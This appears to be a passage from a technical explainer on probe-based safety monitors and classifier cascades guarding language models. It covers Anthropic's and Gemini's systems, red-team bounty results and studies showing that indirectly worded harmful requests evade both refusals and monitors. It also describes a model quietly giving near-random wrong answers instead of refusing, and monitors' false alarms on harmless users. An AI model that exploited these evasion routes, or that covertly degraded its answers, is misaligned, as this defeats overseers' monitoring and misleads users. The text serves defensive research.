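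When the harmful statement was present, a feature labeled "refuse and redirect" became active on the query side and, together with features for harmful content on the key side, lowered the scores. Suppose the right option normally scored 4 and the wrong one 2. If the right option looked more harmful, it might lose 3 points while the wrong one lost 1. Both would then score 1, and the choice would be close to random. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Making the wrong option look more harmful restored it to 81%, as this account predicts, but making the right one look less harmful didn't work consistently, so the explanation is incomplete.

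An accuracy of 48.1% is close to random guessing between two options. A model that always chose the wrong option would score zero, but it would reveal every answer to a user who noticed the pattern, as the reversed stories do. Near-random answers conceal the information better. They also do more harm to an honest user whom the model has misjudged, because about half of them are right and the user can't tell which.

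The base model, before Anthropic trained it to be an assistant, was unaffected by the harmful statements. The researchers found similar interactions when users described medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice. In those cases the model openly referred the user to a doctor or offered a template for a legitimate invoice. The same mechanism may produce a visible refusal when the model can write freely and a wrong answer when it can only choose between two letters. If so, a builder who strengthens refusal in the activations should check how the model behaves in multiple-choice questions, forms and other formats where it can't decline.

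The usual argument for silence, as with the hidden limits that Anthropic withdrew from Fable 5, is that attackers can probe a visible safeguard. When the safeguard protects a secret, a refusal may also be a clue, but only if it depends on the secret. If the trigger responds to the kind of request, the system can say "I can't discuss my instructions" every time without revealing anything about their content. A clinic's chatbot can likewise tell anyone who asks about a patient or a stranger that it never confirms whether someone is a patient.

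Telling the user that information was withheld is therefore the better default. It reveals little when the rule is uniform, and it avoids the extra harm to users when a false alarm is hidden from them. PromptKeeper's silent replacement is harder to justify for ordinary customers, since the new reply doesn't use the operator's instructions and may state a general refund policy that the shop doesn't follow. Silent replacement makes more sense where the operator can't define the forbidden requests in advance. A deliberately false answer is the hardest to justify, because the user may act on it.

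Goel and colleagues' results also suggest that a monitor inside the model could replace an answer with an open refusal when the "correct answer" feature favours one option but the model gives the other. The researchers didn't build such a monitor, and it would miss cases like the 7% in which the feature favoured the wrong option.

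## Running the monitor in a deployed system

A probe that can trigger a refusal by itself needs a strict threshold, because each false alarm denies a user an answer. If the probe only selects exchanges for a stronger classifier to check, most of its false alarms add only a little computation and perhaps a short wait. The operator can then loosen the probe's threshold and catch more harmful requests. Cunningham and colleagues built Anthropic's production system as a cascade for this reason, and Kramár and colleagues tested a different kind of cascade on Gemini.

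Suppose probe scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 0 for harmless exchanges and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold that flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges would catch 39% of harmful ones, and a threshold that flags 5.5% would catch 92%. With the second threshold, the second classifier would have to clear about 99% of the harmless exchanges it receives to bring the overall false-positive rate back to 0.05%. This is hard because those are the harmless exchanges with the highest probe scores.

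The second classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates. If the probe escalates 92% of harmful exchanges and the classifier flags 90% of those, the cascade catches only about 83%. The second check is especially useful for scientists, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their text classifiers did.

### Anthropic's production system

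Anthropic's system screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout each exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and which reads the request and reply together. The system then combines the two logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities:

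final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the system refuses whenever the final score is above zero, and the probe's logit is 4. If the classifier's logit is −4, the final score is 0.4 and the system refuses. If the classifier's logit is −6, the final score is −0.5 and the reply continues. The classifier can therefore reverse the probe's result only if its logit has the opposite sign and is at least 1.22 times as large in magnitude. Including the probe's score helps because the probe and classifier make partly different errors.

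From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in shadow on Sonnet 4.5's production traffic, scoring real exchanges without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, which cleared about 99% of what it received, leaving 0.05% of all traffic flagged. The paper's 0.05% figure covers all traffic, so some of the flags may have been correct, although Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries.

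Cunningham and colleagues compare this system with three earlier designs that use only text classifiers:

| Design | Computation, relative to the oldest design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
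| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in its 2025 paper on the first Constitutional Classifiers, and calls the change an 87% drop. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of that older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about 32%. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one, so the reason to use the probe is that it needs less compute, rather than that it reduces refusals.

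### Where the savings come from

The final system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier, but the probe accounts for only part of that reduction. An updated classifier model and a more efficient serving pipeline had already cut computation by a factor of three, and splitting the work between two text classifiers brought the total reduction to a factor of 5.4.

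Replacing the smaller classifier with a probe then cut compute by another factor of about eight. In the cascade of two text classifiers, the smaller one used about a third as much compute per input as the larger one and ran on all traffic, while the larger one ran on about 10%. The total was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, so the new total is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43. Most of the saving comes from removing the smaller classifier, and the rest from escalating less.

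Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the first Constitutional Classifiers. The text classifier uses the same amount of computation whichever model it protects, so the system would add about 5% for a model that needed a fifth as much computation as Opus 4.0.

### What the red-teaming found

Anthropic offered outside testers rewards of up to $35,000 for finding ways past the safeguards. Each tester looked for one strategy that would make the model answer eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, according to an automated grader.

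Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. The system's rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts was the lowest of the four designs. No tester found a universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions at that level of detail.

One discovered vulnerability is too few to rank the final system above the cascade of text classifiers. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of producing one or none. Even at the oldest design's rate, that chance would be about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger. The tests also used different protected models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions before testing the last two designs. The evidence does support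 the claim that the probe saved a lot of computation without an obvious loss of protection.

Finding no universal jailbreak is also limited evidence of robustness. Testers in the bounty programme found none for the cascade of text classifiers either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Gemini's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues let the probe make the decision when its score is extreme and ask a language model about the rest. With a lower threshold t₀ and an upper threshold t₁, the rule is:

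| Probe score | Decision |
|---|---|
| t₀ or lower | Pass |
| Between t₀ and t₁ | Ask the language model |
| t₁ or higher | Flag |

Anthropic's system sends every high-scoring request to its classifier. Kramár and colleagues' rule skips this second check for scores above an upper threshold, so it can't correct a false alarm in that range. The upper threshold also saves little computation when harmful requests are rare. If 8% of traffic fell between the thresholds and 0.1% above them, sending that 0.1% to the language model as well would increase the number of calls by only about 1%. The threshold's more important benefit is that it prevents the language model from overruling the probe where the probe is more reliable.

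To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with the language model judging everything. They then transfer cases to the probe from both ends, treating the lowest scores as harmless and the highest as harmful. Each transfer saves one call and changes the weighted error, the average that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. If the probe takes k₀ cases from the bottom and k₁ from the top, the change in error is

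L(k₀) + R(k₁)

where L and R are the changes from each end. The two parts don't affect each other, so an algorithm can always make the cheapest available transfer next. The error can fall along the way, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

An operator with a fixed budget might want an average cost between those of two of the resulting settings, and could get it by choosing between them at random for each request. Kramár and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by resubmitting a request until it gets the setting more favourable to the attacker. An operator who uses the setting with the lowest error doesn't need to choose at random.

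On the test data, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had a weighted error of 2.04% and the selected probe alone had 2.64%. A cascade of the two, which sends only some requests to Flash, had a lower error than either. Kramár and colleagues report that the best setting sends 8% of requests to Flash in their main results, but about 3% in an appendix. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. If every request cost the same to check, that would mean sending about 2% of them to Flash, which is closer to the appendix figure. However, the cost estimate may describe a different setting, or the requests sent to Flash may have been unusually short.

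The saving is much more certain than the improvement in accuracy, because the 95% intervals are wide and those for most settings overlap. A probe's interval reflects how much its error would change if the researchers trained another 100 versions and picked the best, while Flash's reflects only the limited size of the test set. The researchers also varied the cascade's thresholds on the test data, which may make the best setting look slightly better than it is.

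As the second stage, the larger and more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results than Flash at every cost, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of Pro's reasoning before it answered.

Kramár and colleagues say that these findings informed the probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates and costs they report come from experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the live system may use different thresholds or a different cascade.

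### The cost of one token

A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. If it reads every layer of a model with L layers and d numbers per activation, it needs about 2Ld operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues work this out for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, using 46 layers and 4,096 numbers:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations

A separate classifier needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A small one with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many as the probe. If Gemma's layer count and width were both 50% larger, the classifier would still need more than 9,000 times as many.

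Measured delays can be similarly small. *AASE* (2026) reports that probes added 0.002 milliseconds when the model was already running, and that its own method took 33 milliseconds, compared with 306 for Llama Guard 3. The 33 milliseconds presumably include running the model that supplies the activations, which a deployed system has to do anyway.

### Getting activations out of the server

The probe takes little compute only if it has access to the activations. Zhang and colleagues note that standard serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang don't routinely expose attention weights or gradients. Reading activations also requires settings specific to each model, such as which layers to use.

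It is usually better to compute the score where the activations already are than to send them elsewhere. At two bytes per number, the all-layer activations in the Gemma example take up about 377 kilobytes per token, or 3.8 gigabytes for a request of 10,000 tokens. The score takes up a few bytes. An all-layer probe doesn't even need to hold all the activations at once, because its score is a sum over layers:

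score = b + Σₗ wₗ · hₗ

Here hₗ is the activation at layer l and wₗ contains the probe's weights for that layer. The server can add each layer's contribution as soon as it computes that layer, then discard the activation.

The server also has to keep the probe's running state, such as its moving average, from one token to the next. In conversations with several turns, servers often cache the attention keys and values for earlier text instead of recomputing the activations for those tokens. A probe that restarted at each turn would miss the cached text, so the server has to store the probe's state with the cache and restore the right version if the user edits an earlier message.

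Bugs in the infrastructure code can disable a good classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that such bugs could act as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the complete system in each environment where it runs. For example, an operator can send known harmful test requests through every product, including in long conversations and after a cached turn, and check that the system refuses each one.

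### From a high score to a halt

If the second classifier takes 300 milliseconds to check an escalated exchange and the model writes 50 tokens a second, the model will write 15 more tokens before the classifier finishes. The system can hold those tokens back until then, which delays only the escalated exchanges. If 5.5% of exchanges are escalated once each, the average delay across all exchanges would be about 17 milliseconds.

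One classifier check may not be enough, because a reply that passes can become harmful later. If the probe's score stays high, the system needs a rule for when to run the classifier again. Running it after every token would take a lot of compute. Anthropic's earlier exchange classifier processed new tokens in batches, and an operator could similarly repeat the classifier check after each batch.

An agent that runs commands is harder to stop in time, because withholding its text doesn't undo commands it has already run. In Anthropic's exploit-building test, Fable 5's safeguards took an average of 27 turns to raise a flag, and an agent could have run many commands in that time. A safer design would hold each command from an escalated exchange until the classifier has judged it.

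The operator must also decide what to do with escalated exchanges when the second classifier is overloaded or unavailable. Letting them through would give attackers a reason to overload it, while blocking them would interrupt 5.5% of traffic instead of 0.05%. The second classifier accounts for nearly all of the safeguard's cost, so doubling the escalation rate would nearly double that cost.

### One probe for each model

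A probe works only with the model weights it was trained on, whereas a text classifier can guard several models. In Anthropic's public bug bounty for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, for example, participants attacked a version of Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Anthropic could reuse the text classifier, but it had to train a new probe on Opus 4.8's activations using the same training data. It acknowledges that the two systems were similar but not identical, so the results don't transfer exactly.

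An operator with five models needs five probes, each with its own threshold. Retraining a probe takes little work once the labelled examples exist. Cunningham and colleagues used about a quarter of their training data because more didn't improve the probe. But the new probe has to be ready when the updated model is, and even a small update to the weights can change the threshold the probe needs.

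### Shadow running, records and appeals

In a shadow run, the monitor scores live traffic but doesn't block anything, so an operator can measure the load and flag rate before it affects users. The operator can't measure recall without already knowing which exchanges were harmful. A shadow run also can't show how attackers would respond to being blocked, so the operator has to test that separately through red-teaming.

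Average rates from a shadow run can hide severe problems for particular users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Fable 5 by the evaluation company Vals AI. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable 5 refused, but 55.56% when Vals AI counted those refusals as failures. The safeguards had therefore intervened on more than a third of the questions. Yet counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score across Vals AI's tests only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

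Ordinary users also noticed false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, at launch, asking "What is protein?" was enough to move a conversation to the weaker model. The biology safeguards may not use activations, but an activation-based system would need the same ways to find and correct such errors.

To investigate a complaint, the operator needs a record of the exchange, both scores, the thresholds, and the versions of the model, probe and classifier. Without the versions, the operator may be unable to reproduce the decision after an update. Keeping such records reduces users' privacy. thezvi notes that people who use Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

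Appealing each refusal would be slow for someone who works on sensitive subjects every day. Anthropic instead offers some professionals standing exemptions. Its Cyber Verification Program gives approved security workers access to Opus 4.8 for work that Fable 5 blocks, and its Life Sciences Verification Program applies looser biology safeguards to approved researchers. These exemptions solve the problem only for users who can prove what they do, so a student or hobbyist still depends on the classifier getting better.

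### Probes in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, describe probes in several 2026 releases. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, with probes monitoring three categories of cybersecurity use, according to *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of that part of the card. Fable 5 followed in June with its two-stage cybersecurity safeguard. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports the same design for Claude Opus 5.

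The monitors' design has stayed much the same while the rules they enforce have changed. Opus 5's safeguards allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, where the search is more likely to be part of an attack. Anthropic similarly allowed source code searches in Fable 5.1 but kept the other restrictions close to Fable 5's. An operator can make this kind of change by relabelling examples and retraining the detectors, without retraining the protected model.

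OpenAI's 2025 system cards describe a cascade with a different first stage. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier identifies sensitive topics, such as biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, judges the content. A topic filter escalates ordinary biology homework along with dangerous requests, so the compute it requires depends on how often users raise the topic. Anthropic instead trains its first stage to recognise attempts to get past the safeguards.

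The Fable 5 card also reports that the public bounty for testing the model's cybersecurity safeguards had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June. These produced no universal jailbreak, but two jailbreaks worked on single, simpler tasks. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, so the test was easier to withstand than a determined attack.

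The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had more success. Its testers got the model to answer individual questions about offensive hacking within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a long one. Anthropic expects the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but does not expect them to be unbreakable.

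Anthropic treats these classifiers as one of several safeguards, along with access controls, refusal training and monitoring after the fact. The tests measured several of these safeguards together, so when an attack failed, the probe may have caught it or the model may have refused on its own.

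## Testing whether the trigger adds protection

A trigger adds protection only when it flags a harmful request that the model would have answered. If the model would have refused anyway, the flag changes little except the wording of the refusal. Ordinary recall counts both kinds of flag equally, so it can favour the wrong monitor. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other 40:

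| | Flagged, of 60 refused | Flagged, of 40 answered | Ordinary recall | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 57 | 6 | 63% | 15% |
| Monitor B | 21 | 24 | 45% | 60% |

Monitor A has higher recall, but it lets 34 harmful answers through, while B lets through only 16. The effect of a false alarm also depends on the model's own response, since flagging a harmless request makes little difference to the user if the model was about to refuse it. A useful test therefore has to record both whether each request is harmful and how the protected model would respond without the monitor.

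### Karne's three wordings

Karne ran such a test on 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each request had an indirect version that implied its aim, a direct one that stated it plainly, and a blunt one that stated it without softening. One version was the original, and a language model wrote the other two. Two people checked 100 sets and agreed that the versions asked for the same thing in at least 97% of cases. They often disagreed with the intended order of the direct and blunt versions, so comparisons between those two are less reliable than comparisons with the indirect version.

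Karne sent every version to Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. The model answered 340 requests in indirect wording, 71 in direct wording and 12 in blunt wording.

To check whether the indirect versions were just milder requests that deserved an answer, Karne had the answers graded against the original request. The analysis covered 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. For 297 of them, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Human annotators who read a sample of about 200 answers rated nearly all of them harmful.

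Karne then set seven monitors to flag 1% of harmless WildChat prompts. The next table shows how many of the indirect requests they caught:

| Monitor | Reads | Caught, of requests the model refused | Caught, of requests it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | Activations | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 66% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% |
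| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% |

The linear probe's overall recall of 43% is misleading because about three-quarters of its correct flags were on requests that the model refused in all eight attempts. The two best text guards caught about twice as many answered requests as any activation monitor. One of them, gpt-oss-safeguard, has 120 billion parameters and reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict, so it takes far more compute to run than a probe.

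Severity could explain some of the gap, since the model may answer milder requests, which monitors should also score lower. Karne found the same gap in each of eight categories of harm for the text guards taken together. Most text guards also showed the gap with a second model, Qwen3-32B, though gpt-oss-safeguard caught refused and answered indirect requests at about the same rate. Karne didn't repeat the activation tests on Qwen3-32B.

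### Why the model and its monitors miss the same requests

Karne's explanation is that the model and the monitors both treat blunt wording as evidence of harm. To test this, Karne measured each request's activation along a harmfulness direction, in standard deviations of the scores for harmless prompts. Indirect requests that the model refused averaged 3.1, and those it answered averaged 1.2. Latent Guard's threshold on this scale was 2.1, so it caught most of the refused requests and missed most of the answered ones. When the 344 requests were changed from blunt wording to wording that the model answered, their scores fell by 3.8 on average.

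The text guards don't read Gemma's activations, but at least one has a similar weakness. Karne computed the average change in Qwen3Guard's own activations from indirect to blunt versions of a request. Karne then added half of that change to Qwen3Guard's activations for indirect requests that Gemma had answered, leaving their text unchanged. The share that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 91%. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect. A vector computed from indirect and blunt versions of harmless requests raised the share to 70%, so the guard responds to bluntness itself. Karne calls this consistent with the explanation rather than proof of it, since the test involved one guard and one kind of intervention.

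### Looser thresholds and combined monitors

A looser threshold catches more of these requests. The table shows how many of the 344 each monitor let through at three false-positive rates:

| Monitor | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 270 | 160 | 107 |
| Attention probe | 259 | 130 | 93 |
| Latent Guard | 261 | 199 | 170 |
| WildGuard | 177 | 80 | 39 |

At every setting, the monitors still flagged a larger share of refused requests than of answered ones. A 5% false-positive rate would suit only the first stage of a cascade. At that rate, the attention probe would send 62% of the 344 requests to the second check, compared with 25% at a 1% rate.

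The choice of harmless prompts had an effect of similar size in the opposite direction. When Karne set the 1% thresholds on LMSYS-Chat-1M instead of WildChat, the attention probe let through 328 of the 344 requests and the linear probe let through 326.

Combining monitors rarely improved on the best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, which let through 153 requests at a 1% false-positive rate. A stack of all seven, which flagged a request if any one monitor did, let through 184 when its total false-positive rate was also 1%. Karne also averaged two monitors' rankings of each request. Of the 21 pairs, only WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard beat the best single monitor, letting through 133.

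The pairs look somewhat better when compared with their own members. Qwen3Guard alone let through 245 requests and the linear probe alone 270, but averaging their rankings reduced this to 225. Averaging beat both members in seven pairs, including all three that joined Qwen3Guard to an activation monitor, but by only 8 to 27 requests. It generally failed when one monitor was much weaker than the other. A probe may add a little to a text guard of similar strength, but in this test it added nothing to the best guard.

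### Retraining a text guard

Since wording caused much of the problem, Karne tried to train it out of Qwen3Guard. The training set used 450 of the 647 requests, and the other 197 were for testing. Of those 197, the model had answered 105 in indirect wording. Karne reset the threshold to 1% false positives on WildChat after each kind of training:

| Training data | Answered requests caught | False alarms, harmless indirect requests | False alarms, harmless requests with alarming words | Recall on 24 other test sets |
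|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, with corrections for alarming words | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

All the retraining sets included harmless prompts, but those for the second and third rows included them only in their ordinary wording. The third version caught nearly everything because it had learned to treat indirect wording itself as unsafe. Adding harmless prompts in all three wordings mostly removed that shortcut.

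The remaining problem was false alarms on harmless requests with violent words. The corrections in the last row halved these false alarms by adding more harmless examples with such words and a penalty for moving harmless scores away from the original guard's. The corrected version still raised 12 times as many of these false alarms as the original guard, and its recall on persuasive requests was 13 percentage points lower than without the corrections.

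Karne also tried a more obvious remedy, adding 1,350 safe prompts to the training data in the second row. The prompts came from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. This made the guard worse, cutting its recall on answered requests from 42% to 4%. Many OR-Bench prompts mention sensitive subjects indirectly, as disguised attacks do, and the guard learned to treat that style as safe.

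The 89% may be too high, because the same language model rewrote the training and test requests and the guard could have learned that model's style. The gain of 11 percentage points on the 24 other test sets is a better guide to what an operator could expect. Karne didn't retrain any activation monitor, so it's unknown whether a probe would improve as much.

### Judging the request or predicting the refusal

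Mishra and colleagues compared monitors with the protected model's own refusals, counting each refusal as a detection. They tested 38 "readers", each a combination of a scoring method, a training set and a token position, on 15 open models. Their main test set contained 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, all with misleading wording. Some harmful requests used misspellings, technical terms or persuasive arguments, and some harmless ones contained violent words. Both groups also included requests wrapped in jailbreak-style text. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

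A reader can score well on such a test for two reasons, which Mishra and colleagues write as

score = a × judgment + b × plan + error

Here "judgment" is the model's assessment of how harmful the request is, and "plan" is its tendency to refuse. A monitor that mostly reflects the plan can't flag a harmful request that the model has no tendency to refuse. The weights a and b can't be estimated directly, because the judgment and the plan depend on the same request and usually agree.

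The researchers therefore looked at requests on which two models disagreed. For models A and B, let π_AB be the probability that A's monitor gives a higher score to a request that A refused and B answered than to one that A answered and B refused. Let π_BA be the same quantity for B's monitor and B's refusals. Their statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If the two monitors' scores matched on every request, the better they followed A's refusals, the worse they would follow B's, by the same amount. For example, if π_AB were 0.7, π_BA would be 0.3 and Π would be zero. If each monitor instead followed its own model's refusals with a probability of 0.7, Π would be 0.4.

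On a separate set of 1,048 prompts, Latent Guard had a Π of 0.04 when it read the last token of the instruction and 0.23 when it read the last template token. A score based on the model's own probability of opening with a refusal had a Π of 0.45. The reading at the instruction token therefore mostly reflects a judgment that the models share, while the later reading follows each model's own plan. A low Π doesn't fully rule out a plan, because a tendency to refuse that all the models share would also cancel out.

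The next table compares detection with every monitor held to the false-alarm rate of the model's own refusals. The figures are medians across the 15 models:

| Detector | Training examples per class | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusal | – | – | 32% |
| Latent Guard, last instruction token | 100 | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard, last template token | 100 | 0.78 | 44% |
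| Linear probe, last instruction token | 2,000 | 0.81 | 32% |
| TF-IDF word classifier | 2,000 | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 2,000 | 0.79 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Its own training set | 0.81 | 40% |

The word classifier had 20 times as many training examples as the original Latent Guard, but that explains little of its lead, because Latent Guard's AUROC rose only to 0.65 when it was trained on the same amount of data. The linear probe did about as well as a classifier that used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate small model produces to summarize a text.

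The 44% for the last template token overstates the gain over the model's own refusals. The median improvement within each model was 7.4 percentage points, and part of that came from the researchers identifying refusals by searching each reply for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. In a check of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. The model may therefore have already declined or harmlessly answered many of the extra requests that the monitor caught.

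More training data also made a linear probe at the last template token catch fewer harmful requests, whereas a probe that read a judgment of harm should have improved. With 100 training examples per class, the probe caught 8.2 percentage points more harmful requests than refusal did, but with 2,000 per class it caught 2.5 points fewer. The extra harm labels had apparently moved the probe away from the refusal signal that made it successful.

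These comparisons show how well a monitor could replace refusal, but an operator would use both. A monitor that catches fewer requests than refusal does can still help if it catches some that the model doesn't refuse. Models refused 4.7% of the harmful requests that included persuasive arguments, and most activation readers caught more of them, up to 26% at the last instruction token. A probe trained on 2,000 examples per class also ranked these requests better than the sentence-embedding classifier did in all 15 models, by 0.11 AUROC. This is the study's best evidence that activations contain useful information a text classifier misses.

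When the researchers set thresholds using only harmless requests with alarming words, the well-trained probes caught far more harmful requests than refusal did. But at its threshold, the linear probe at the instruction token also flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrapping, compared with 4% for refusal.

### Evidence that probes add something

Cunningham and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about their probe on Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 weapons-related exchanges, which they also used to compare training methods. The probe nearly matched a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat a smaller text classifier. They filtered refusals out of the successful attacks, so the comparison depends on exchanges in which the model gave harmful help. This standard is close to Karne's, although their attack success rates aren't comparable with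 Karne's recall.

The probe's ranking of the jailbreak attempts correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings did with each other. The probe must have contributed useful information, not just noise, because combining it with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either alone, and more than combining the two text classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which makes every combination look a little better than it is. Equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the choice of weights probably doesn't explain the result.

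McKenzie and colleagues also found that probes and text monitors make different errors. Their probes on Llama-3.3-70B, trained on synthetic conversations, had an average AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55% but needed about a million times as much computation.

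In the cascade, the probe scored every conversation, and a language model also scored those nearest the median, where the probe was least certain. The system then averaged the two scores. The cascade usually worked better than either monitor alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. It didn't beat the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but came close with a fraction of the compute.

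This is only indirect evidence about refusals, because many high-stakes conversations are legitimate requests for medical or financial advice. GPT-4o also produced the labels, so the probes may have learned its particular criteria for high stakes. Single words could also cause errors. In one test, a probe classified a harmless question about food delivery as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

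### What could explain the different results

The studies differ in several ways that could affect whether a probe helps:

| Study | What the monitor reads | Layers | Result of adding a probe to a text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karne | Request | One for probes, eight for Latent Guard | Small gains with a guard of similar strength, none with the best guards |
| Mishra and colleagues | Request | One for probes, all for the original Latent Guard | Not tested |
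| Cunningham and colleagues | Request and reply | All | Fewer attacks got through |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Full text of each example, including conversations | One | Usually better, except with the strongest monitor |

The number of layers probably isn't the main reason. Anthropic's probe improved with more layers, but McKenzie and colleagues found complementary errors with a single layer. Latent Guard used eight layers in Karne's test and caught about the same share of answered requests as the single-layer probes. That result doesn't rule out some benefit from reading more layers, because a method that averages layers may waste information that a trained probe could use.

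Access to the reply is a more plausible reason for Anthropic's high detection rates, because a useful answer has to include the harmful details even when an indirect request only implies its aim. Anthropic reports that text classifiers that read requests and replies together cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, compared with an older system that checked them separately. But reading the reply would help both a text guard and a probe, so it doesn't explain why their errors differ. McKenzie and colleagues also found different errors in a task that didn't depend on whether the model gave a harmful answer.

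Training data is the best-supported way to improve recall. Karne raised a text guard's recall on answered requests from 24% to 89% by changing only its training. In Mishra and colleagues' study, the linear probe's advantage on persuasive requests required 2,000 examples per class. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes with as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would be used, and with more examples the probes beat every prompted monitor. Anthropic trained its probe for one area of harm, using the same kind of data as for its text classifiers, while Karne trained probes on 3,000 general safety prompts.

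The benefit of combining two monitors also depends on their relative strength. Anthropic's probe was almost as good as the classifier it joined, and combining them helped. In the other two studies that tested combinations, a probe improved some weaker or medium-strength monitors but not the strongest one. A probe is likely to add less if the existing text guard is very good, though it may still save money as a first stage.

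### Asking the model itself

A simpler alternative is to ask the model whether it is about to refuse. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict this, then sent each request again in a new conversation to see whether the model refused. The 300 requests ranged from safe questions to clearly harmful ones, and each had two paraphrases.

Overall accuracy ranged from 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%. Confidence helped identify errors in some models but not others. Claude Sonnet 4.5's most confident predictions were right 98.3% of the time, compared with only 76.3% for Llama's.

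If a model predicts that it will answer a dangerous request and then does, the prediction is correct but doesn't flag the request as dangerous. Self-prediction is a good baseline for a probe at the last template token, which also mainly predicts refusal, but a harm monitor has to flag dangerous requests even when the model would answer them.

Anthropic tried a more relevant form of self-assessment in October 2026, in which the model judged the conversation after it had replied. At a 1% false-positive rate, the model caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged. This measures agreement with the classifier, so harm that the classifier missed doesn't lower the figure. It also isn't directly comparable with the 21% to 24% in Karne's test, where the monitors saw only the request and had to identify requests that the model answered.

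Self-assessment needs no access to activations and no separate detector, but the model has to generate an additional judgment. It can't block a reply that the user sees before the check is finished. An operator could hold back each reply until the model has checked it, which delays the reply, or use self-assessment to review conversations afterwards.

### A test protocol

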